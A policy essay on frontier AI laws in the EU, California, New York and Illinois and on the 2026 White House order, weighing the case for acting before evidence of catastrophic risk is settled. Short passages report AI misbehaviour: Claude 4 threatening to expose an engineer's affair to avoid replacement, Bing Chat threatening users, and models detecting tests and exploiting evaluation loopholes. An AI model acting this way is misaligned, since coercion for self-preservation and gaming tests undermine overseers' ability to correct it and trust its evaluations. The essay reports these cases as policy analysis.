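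**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually let a state require plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but are more suspicious if it demands an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

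A developer could argue that whether its model poses a catastrophic risk is just as disputed. The states would reply that a safety report describes tests of the company's own product and could prevent physical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine also anticipates a claim that the RAISE Act forces developers to adopt "ideological" safety standards set by the state. This claim doesn't fit the frontier laws well, because they let each company choose its own standards. Illinois's law is harder to defend because it makes a company publish an auditor's criticisms on its own website, although listed companies already have to publish their financial auditors' opinions.

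Even a successful speech claim might not end these laws, because the duties to report incidents to officials and to protect employees do not depend on publication. The Illinois Act also has a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

### One national rule or several state rules

The usual argument for a national rule is that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. So far this is a small problem, because the states have copied one another. Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections with the same compute and revenue thresholds. But later states may not do the same. Illinois accepted the argument for uniformity within its own borders. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that its law stops cities from regulating frontier models.

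Other reasons for a federal law are stronger. The federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists, and it already tests models. It could afford a larger technical staff than Illinois, and Congress could set fines large enough to matter to a company with $50 billion in revenue. A national law would also give voters in every state a say. People in Ohio now live with what legislators in California, New York and Illinois decide.

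The main argument for state action is that Congress has not passed a law. Without the state laws, American developers would have only a voluntary testing scheme and a voluntary accord. States can also test different approaches. Congress can copy the Illinois audits if they prove useful, and only one state will have to repeal them if they prove to be an expensive formality. The three main proposals in Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

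Ideally, federal rules would replace state ones only once they are in force and at least as strict. Illinois law already comes close to this. It lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agrees that the federal requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits are equivalent. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks the Illinois law, so the state can still take it to court. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reporting. The White House accord would not qualify in any of the three states, because its four layers do not include a duty to report incidents to anyone outside the company.

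## How lawmakers justified acting before the evidence was settled

No general-purpose model had caused a catastrophe when lawmakers wrote these rules, so they had to explain why they were acting anyway. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the gravest risks "more speculative" and described the problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts had prepared. If policymakers act on thin evidence, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

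In 2023, EU lawmakers had to decide whether to act before the evidence was settled. California lawmakers faced the same choice in 2024 and 2025, followed soon afterwards by lawmakers in New York and Illinois, and by the White House in 2026. Opponents won changes to the text every time.

### The EU adds models to a law about uses

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI by its use. A company would owe duties if its software sorted job applicants or helped run a power grid, but a model with no particular purpose did not fit any category. National governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, then chairing their negotiations in the Council of the EU, drafted a clause on general-purpose systems in November 2021, mainly to exempt them. France, the next chair, proposed duties for them in May 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December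 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later.

ChatGPT made the question urgent and gave politicians a general-purpose model to try. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a text with a separate article on foundation models. It would have required their developers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. In the recitals, the numbered statements of reasons that open an EU law, members admitted "significant uncertainty on the way foundation models will evolve". They treated this uncertainty as a reason to settle who was responsible, though it could equally have been a reason to wait.

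More than 150 executives, from companies including Renault, Heineken and Siemens, replied in an open letter that the Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy made much of the same argument in a joint paper. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. France and Germany also each had a young company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the duties.

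The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave models out, and the two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It gave every model provider documentation duties and reserved the heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By outside estimates, only one or two models had passed that threshold at the time, and neither was European. Open-source developers got their partial exemption. The three governments' codes of conduct became the Code of Practice, which is a way to comply with the binding duties rather than a substitute for them.

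The evidence behind the chapter was thin. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment predated it. In recital 110, lawmakers listed risks such as models that copy themselves and lower barriers to making weapons, and attributed the list to "international approaches". They were mostly citing other governments' concerns and did not refer to any test of a model.

### California's veto and second attempt

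According to the Assembly committee, SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cloud companies would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. If a model caused harm, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

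OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Amendments in August 2024 had already softened it, for example by requiring developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, but he agreed with its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, about the timing. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected to the bill's design. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict on large models doing basic tasks. Those two objections point towards different bills, one wider and one narrower. He also complained that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI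 systems and capabilities".

To get that analysis, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Although Li had lobbied against SB 1047, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) described the group's principles as surprisingly similar to those of the vetoed bill. In a March 2025 draft, the group argued that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The final report, published that June, recommended that developers disclose their risks and safeguards, that outsiders evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect incident reports from developers and users. It also recommended thresholds that officials could change.

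The group told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The Assembly committee answered that a search engine might point someone to a list of deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could combine the information and guide them through making one.

In July 2025, Wiener turned SB 53, until then mainly a whistleblower bill, into a transparency law based on the report. He summed up the main difference from SB 1047 as "No liability." In its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature credited the group with "sound principles" and cited the report and its own hearings for "advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". The legislature wrote that "there is concern" about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not assert that any model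 could already cause a catastrophe. That concern is enough to justify a duty to publish, but it would have been a weak basis for SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, earlier versions | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Maximum penalty | 30% of training compute cost, for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million |
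| Who could update the scope | A state board and agency | The attorney general | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Opponents won most of the changes between the last two columns, although the lower casualty figure made the law broader. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted amendments. Against the bill, they quoted a warning in the experts' own report that a test of company size could miss firms like China's DeepSeek, which had built an influential model while still small. The criticism was fair, and Newsom had made a similar one in his veto. But the sponsors had widened that gap by raising the revenue threshold to satisfy opponents. The trade groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked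 for 60 days to correct mistakes.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul took nearly all the time she had before signing it. During that time, the technology industry lobbied against the stronger rules the bill's sponsors wanted, as Andrews describes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version reduced fines to a tenth of their original size and no longer required companies to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic then supported it, mainly because two large states would have similar rules. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the industry, remained opposed. It had called the earlier version an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" laws that would help China win, and announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the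 bill's Assembly sponsor, in his run for Congress.

In Illinois, the developers supported legislation almost from the start. OpenAI testified in April 2026 that three states with matching laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel" (quoted in Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced the bill in May, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

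Most of the opposition concerned the yearly audit. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups, called it an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. That objection is misplaced, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Kudon argued more convincingly that $500 million may come to look small as the industry grows, and that start-ups that build on large models could fall within the definition. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor.

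In response to Curran, amendments specified who could carry out an audit and what it should include, moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that the law creates no civil liability. Anthropic and the Senate Republicans were among those who requested or recommended the changes. TechNet, a trade group, still complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

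The votes for the bill, 52 to 5 and 110 to 0, are better evidence that it required little of companies that already published safety frameworks than that lawmakers agreed the danger was proven. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that many of the requirements were "modest" and that the bill reflected what lawmakers thought they could pass.

### Washington changes course

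The Trump administration spent 2025 removing rules on AI developers and trying to stop states from adding any. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare for the model's hacking skills. Only selected partners got access, through Project Glasswing. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in credits for using the model (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*).

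Mythos was a different kind of evidence from a forecast because the vulnerabilities were real and other companies could check and fix them. It also divided the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risk seriously and wanted an order signed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters went further and asked for mandatory testing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was on the other side. He had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through "fearmongering" in October 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

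The White House invited company leaders to the signing of an AI executive order on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Trump cited the race with China: "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead."

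The draft already contained the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement, so opponents could not win it as a concession. The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the main change was to the government's early access to models, which the White House cut from 90 days to 30. That was a significant concession because, as one critic of the draft pointed out, companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, reviewers who used the full period for each model would have about two under review at any time, instead of about six.

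The order barely explains why the policy changed. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but creates "new national security considerations". He did not name Mythos or cite any test or incident, and the same section opens by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

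Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the draft in May, arguing that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would improvise one and probably overreach. The Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, so a voluntary process on paper did not prevent improvisation. By the end of that month, some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

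### The reasons lawmakers gave

California lawmakers justified acting early partly by the speed of AI progress. Wiener said that policymakers "must act with haste", and the legislature described the frontier as "rapidly evolving". The Assembly committee noted that image software could barely tell dogs from cats a decade before a model passed the bar exam in 2023. It also cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as in 2023. Capabilities did advance quickly, but at least at Anthropic, the gains mostly didn't come from that projected growth in compute. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. The committee was therefore partly wrong about the cause of progress, which matters for a law that defines its scope by compute.

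In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI testified that model capabilities double every four months. Capability has no single unit, so the claim is hard to interpret. He may have meant the measured length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which has doubled at roughly that rate.

Some lawmakers wanted to act early because a catastrophe could not be undone. Edly-Allen wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Newsom refused to wait for a catastrophe for the same reason. The California committee cited an exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and methods for making them, within an hour. It also cited researchers who altered a drug-discovery system so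 that it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours.

Neither example fits SB 53 very well. The MIT exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure the marginal risk the experts had asked about. The drug-discovery system was a specialised tool, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models. The committee's evidence on loss of control was more relevant. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The committee acknowledged that such behaviour had appeared only in research settings and that experts disagreed about how much it proved.

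Illinois lawmakers had better evidence a year later. Wisor told them that three leading companies had reported, from their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Companies had sometimes said only that they could not rule this out, but they had little commercial reason to invent such a risk. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, added that the harms were "not theoretical", citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Those events show that people misuse AI, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover inspiring a shooting or a cyberattack that people direct step by step.

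One justification for acting early was that voluntary reporting was uneven. California's legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", though it named none of them. The committee added that companies' reports on their models "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make one model look safer than another just because its developer had written less. Anthropic warned in a letter supporting the bill that, without a legal duty, competition could push companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted to build on the same voluntary practice instead. California's view has held up better, since researchers measured a fall in the largest developers' transparency between 2024 and 2025.

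**Information that only developers hold.** The California experts wrote that AI laboratories "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Their main evidence was that tobacco companies had known smoking caused cancer and concealed it. The analogy is imperfect, because much of the evidence that lawmakers cited about dangerous models came from the developers' own publications. But it does not have to be exact, because lawmakers can require companies to disclose test results without first proving what the tests will show. Those results then help to settle whether stricter rules are necessary.

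The EU made a more practical version of this argument. In recital 101 of the AI Act, lawmakers wrote that model providers have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain", because the firms that build on a model need to understand it. Those firms need that understanding whether or not the model is dangerous.

State officials also justified acting by pointing to federal inaction. Hochul said that New York was acting "as the federal government lags behind". At the Illinois signing, Edly-Allen said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act", and Governor JB Pritzker blamed "special interests" for the delay. Congress had indeed passed no frontier AI law, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

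Sponsors argued that laws in three states could achieve much of what a federal law would. By their estimate, California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, so a developer could hardly avoid all three. Didech said he would have preferred a federal approach but that the technology was moving too fast to wait for one, according to IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*. Congress's inaction explains why a state might go first, but it isn't evidence that legislation was needed. For that, the sponsors still depended on forecasts, laboratory tests and companies' disclosures about their own models.

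## Whether acting early is sound when the risk is uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report* has slightly reworded the evidence dilemma that California's lawmakers cited in 2025. The first edition warned that early rules might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning about waiting too long but adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures. The change matters because a useless rule does little harm if a legislature soon repeals it, but a great deal if it stays in force for twenty years. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its writers include people who disagree about what to do, among them Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor.

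In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described an older form of the problem. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were rare, for example, a city could have planned its suburbs around trams, but few people foresaw the smog. By the time everyone knew about the smog, families had moved to places that only a car could reach, so hardly anyone could give up driving.

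Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose errors they can recognise quickly and correct cheaply. This is a useful test for an early AI law. It favours a rule that a legislature can drop after two years over one that companies and officials must spend billions of dollars adapting to.

AI fits Collingridge's claim that technologies become harder to control over time, since nobody can recall published weights and thousands of firms build on the same few models. His claim that knowledge arrives with time is less certain to hold for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release became harder in 2025, because models more often recognised that they were in a test and exploited loopholes in evaluations. A legislature that waits could therefore face more capable models and less reliable tests. Wide use would still reveal harms that no laboratory test would, and the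 same report found growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. But waiting mostly produces evidence about common harms rather than the rare ones these laws target.

### How a high bar of evidence can block evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawmakers who demand strong evidence before they pass any rule will block the rules that would have produced that evidence. They say the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can mislead them, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded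 in 1986.

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because making companies document and report is more useful the less anyone knows.

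One paper lists 15 process rules that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety. California's SB 53, which came seven months later, addresses at least seven, including risk assessments, security, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It does not require developers to register their models, document their computing resources or say whether they can shut a model down.

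*Pitfalls* mainly criticized a 2024 statement by Bommasani and 16 others, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The statement held that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. Casper and colleagues found its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to act on, and pointed out that five of its signatories had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. But a duty to publish a safety framework is not very committal, so the two groups disagreed less than the title *Pitfalls* suggests.

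The two groups moved closer still in 2025. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and a larger group (2025) argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. They wanted more testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, legal protection for outside researchers who probe models, and monitoring of harms after release. The group included all three leaders of California's expert panel. The panel's own report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose lead writers were Bommasani and Scott Singer, likewise justified incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how much evidence should justify a stronger rule.

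The argument for evidence-seeking rules is sound, but it only supports rules that produce evidence. California's incident reporting mostly doesn't, because most incidents qualify for reporting only after they have done harm. This in effect restores the high bar of evidence that the rule was supposed to avoid. The EU's training data summaries have a similar problem, since many omit details that researchers would need.

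Casper and colleagues also rely heavily on history. They describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and they challenge the reader to tell those old statements from recent ones about AI. The exercise is effective, but it shows only that the arguments sound alike, and a self-serving request for more evidence can still be justified. The historical cases are also ones in which the warnings came true. AI has had at least one false alarm. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any.

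### The case for waiting, or for acting differently

Few of the people who oppose these laws want governments to do nothing. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules, which apply to how people use software, and add new ones only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Regulating uses has the advantage that each use has an operator and a setting, so officials can see who was harmed and by whom. This works for a bank, which could lose its licence, but it works badly for someone making a pathogen, who is already breaking the law and will not be deterred by another rule. Casado's condition is also difficult to meet without rules for developers, because measuring how much a model adds to what a search engine offers requires a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer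 can supply.

Others would rely on liability. Courts already make careless companies pay for the harm they cause, and because they rule after the harm has happened, a judge does not need to know whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold. Liability also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way of preventing harm. However, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, the victims bear the remaining $80 billion, so the developer has too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

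Liability also gives companies a reason not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later be used against the company in court. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about the Ford Pinto in which the company's internal documents helped the plaintiffs. A developer that fears such a case might prefer not to test its model for dangerous abilities. A legal duty to test and keep records takes away that choice, so disclosure laws can make liability work better without having to replace it.

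In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think it is risky to rely on controlling a few developers. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species.

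Resilience means making society harder to damage, whichever model an attacker uses, and a law about models cannot replace it. A hospital that installs security updates within a day is safer from hacking with any model, including a foreign one that no American law covers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of controlling the materials needed for a biological attack.

But defenders need time and have to know what to prepare for. Software companies could start fixing the flaws Mythos had found because Anthropic told them about the flaws and held the model back. A rule that makes developers disclose dangerous capabilities early would give other defenders the same chance. It would also fit the views of Kapoor and colleagues, who want evidence about AI progress so that society gets early warnings. Their position conflicts more directly with a long pause or a strict licensing system, although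 they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Resilience is also limited by how long some defenses take to put in place, since vaccinating a country takes months even though a company can patch a browser in days.

Regulation may also favor the largest firms. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The state laws reduce this disadvantage by excusing smaller companies from most duties, but critics objected that this exempts small developers with dangerous models. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both objections. A revenue threshold is a reasonable compromise if the duties are light, but it is harder to defend if they are strict, because a small developer's model could do just as much harm.

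The large firms' influence has probably weakened these rules more than it has made them a barrier to competitors. According to CSIS, largely the same companies advised governments on all the frameworks it compared, and the most widely accepted measures are a "minimum common denominator". A law built from such measures does little to keep start-ups out, but it may turn the industry's 2025 practices into a legal standard that companies have little reason to exceed.

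The last objection is that early laws lock in mistaken categories. According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a special category for distilled models, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one in January 2025 that alarmed many people. CSIS points out that the category would have missed small, powerful models that other techniques could produce. New York dropped it before the law took effect. Training compute may also be a mistaken category, since it misses the gains from using more computation when a model answers.

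Waiting does not reliably correct such mistakes. California spent a year consulting experts after the veto of SB 1047 and kept the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues reply that a bad threshold does little damage in a process rule because, at worst, some company fills in unnecessary paperwork. That is true when the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, officials receive no reports about a dangerous model and may think that none exists.

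### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what people have to believe for an early law to be worth its cost. All the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose a law costs $100 million a year. That would be the bill if each of five developers employed 40 extra people at $500,000 each. Suppose also that a disaster causing a loss L has a probability p of happening in any given year, and that the law prevents a share r of that loss. The expected yearly benefit is r × p × L, so the law breaks even when

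r × p = cost / L

For a $1 billion loss, r × p has to be 0.1. For a $100 billion loss, it has to be only 0.001.

| Loss | r × p needed | Yearly probability needed if the law prevents half the loss | Yearly probability needed if it prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1 | 20% | Cannot break even |
| $10 billion | 0.01 | 2% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% |

A law that costs $100 million a year and prevents only 5% of the harm is not worth having against a $1 billion loss, because it would save only $50 million a year even if the loss were certain to happen every year. Against a $100 billion loss, the same law would be worth having if the chance of disaster were more than one in fifty a year. Supporters of these laws therefore rely on the possibility of losses well above $1 billion, the level at which California starts to classify property damage as catastrophic.

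The estimate of r, the share of harm the law would prevent, needs as much support as the estimate of the probability. A law cannot prevent harm from models it does not cover. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026. If half of the danger comes from models below that threshold, r cannot be more than 0.5, however well the law works on the rest.

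Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using p at all. They wrote in *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They are right that nobody can defend a figure such as 0.2%. But a legislature still has to decide whether to pass the bill, and it can justify either choice only by judging whether the benefit exceeds the cost. The formula shows only how confident each side would have to be for its choice to make sense.

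This calculation is also easy to abuse. A supporter can make L as large as necessary, and if L is $100 trillion, r × p needs to be only one in a million. Nobody can tell whether a law reduces a risk by that much. An opponent could answer with an equally speculative disaster that the law might cause, for example by letting a hostile state take the lead.

The calculation leaves out slower innovation, which could cost far more than compliance. If a new generation of models is worth $50 billion a year to its users, a law that delays it by a week costs them about $960 million, nearly ten times the compliance bill. For a $100 billion loss, including that cost would raise the break-even value of r × p from 0.001 to about 0.011. The state laws have no waiting period, so the cost of delay matters mostly for laws that require review before release.

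Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, because a legislature can repeal an unnecessary law but nobody can undo a pandemic. Some of the harm from regulation is irreversible too, since a patient may die before a delayed medicine arrives. But the harm from a disaster would be larger, and it might come without warning, whereas a legislature would have years to notice that a law was slowing research.

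The formula also omits the value of what people learn from a law. It therefore undervalues disclosure laws in particular, because their main purpose is to help people learn.

### Why disclosure needs a weaker case than a ban

Requiring AI developers to disclose information takes less evidence of risk to justify than banning a model's release, partly because disclosure is how regulators find the evidence, much as police need less evidence to get a search warrant than a jury needs to convict.

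Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous, and that if it is, releasing it would cause an expected loss of $10 billion. A ban on its release would prevent all of that loss but would deprive people of useful products worth $2 billion. A legislature that knows nothing more should not pass the ban, because the expected benefit is only $1 billion.

Now suppose that a disclosure law costing $100 million would reveal in time whether the models are dangerous. The legislature could then ban them only if they are dangerous. There is a 10% chance that the ban will be needed, in which case society gains $8 billion, so the information is worth $800 million. After paying for the disclosure law, society is $700 million better off on average. The disclosure law prevents no harm by itself, so r is zero in the first calculation, but it is still worth passing, even though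 the ban on its own is not.

The result does not depend on perfect information. If the disclosures revealed a real danger only half the time, they would still be worth $400 million, and they would break even if they revealed it one time in eight. But the $100 million would be wasted if the legislature would not pass a ban whatever the reports showed, or if the models did their damage before anyone had read the reports.

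To justify a disclosure duty, a legislature needs to show that serious harm is plausible and that developers know things about it that outsiders do not. To justify a ban, it needs good reason to think that a particular kind of model is dangerous, that officials can identify it, and that the harm outweighs the benefits lost.

Mistakes are also easier to notice under a disclosure law than under a ban. If nobody uses the reports, that will be obvious within a few years, and Collingridge would have approved of a rule whose failure is so easy to see. If a ban is mistaken, nobody can study the benefits of the model that was never released, or observe the ordinary use that would have shown it to be safe.

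Casper and colleagues are too confident when they call the downside of mistaken process rules "practically negligible". The trade groups that opposed SB 53 warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers must send to the state. They also quoted the California experts' advice that developers should first disclose specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them. Publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers immediately. This is a good reason to let developers redact some details and report others in confidence, and SB 53 allows both.

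Audits and compulsory testing fall between disclosure and a ban. They cost more than publication and can delay a launch, but they still leave the developer free to release the model. Justifying them should therefore take more evidence than disclosure needs and less than a ban needs. The dispute over requiring government approval before release is hard largely because approval resembles a testing requirement but prohibits release until officials decide.

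### The evidence on cost and pace

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what these laws cost developers. Trade groups complain of "significant costs" in the SB 53 analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but they give no figure. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance costs at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, but that estimate concerned products such as hiring software, not general-purpose models. The $100 million in the calculation above is therefore an assumption.

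Indirect evidence suggests that SB 53 adds little cost for the companies with the most duties, because it mostly formalised what they already did. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. For a developer that already runs the tests and writes the system card, the main extra cost is legal review.

If companies would have done nearly all of this anyway, the law adds little safety as well as little cost. Its remaining benefit is mostly to keep companies from abandoning these practices when competition becomes fiercer. That protection may be very valuable, but it will make a difference only if a company tries to cut back and the law stops it.

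Threats to leave a market have so far been more common than departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Meta did withhold an image-capable version of Llama from the EU in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over training on personal data, an issue under privacy law. No leading developer is known to have left California because of SB 53.

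The clearest delays in 2026 came from the federal government. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July. The same edition covers new models from OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, half a year after SB 53 took effect. These releases make it hard to argue that the law halted development, though the companies might have released even more without it.

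Capabilities have also risen quickly since these laws began to apply. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

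If a legislature had decided in October 2025 to wait a year for better evidence, the AI agents it then had to regulate would have succeeded about sixteen times as often. This supports the claim that waiting is risky, because a year is a short time in lawmaking. It also supports the worry about mistaken categories, since any description of agents' abilities in a 2025 law would have needed rewriting by the end of 2026. Rapid progress is therefore a better argument for general duties to test and report than for detailed rules about particular abilities.

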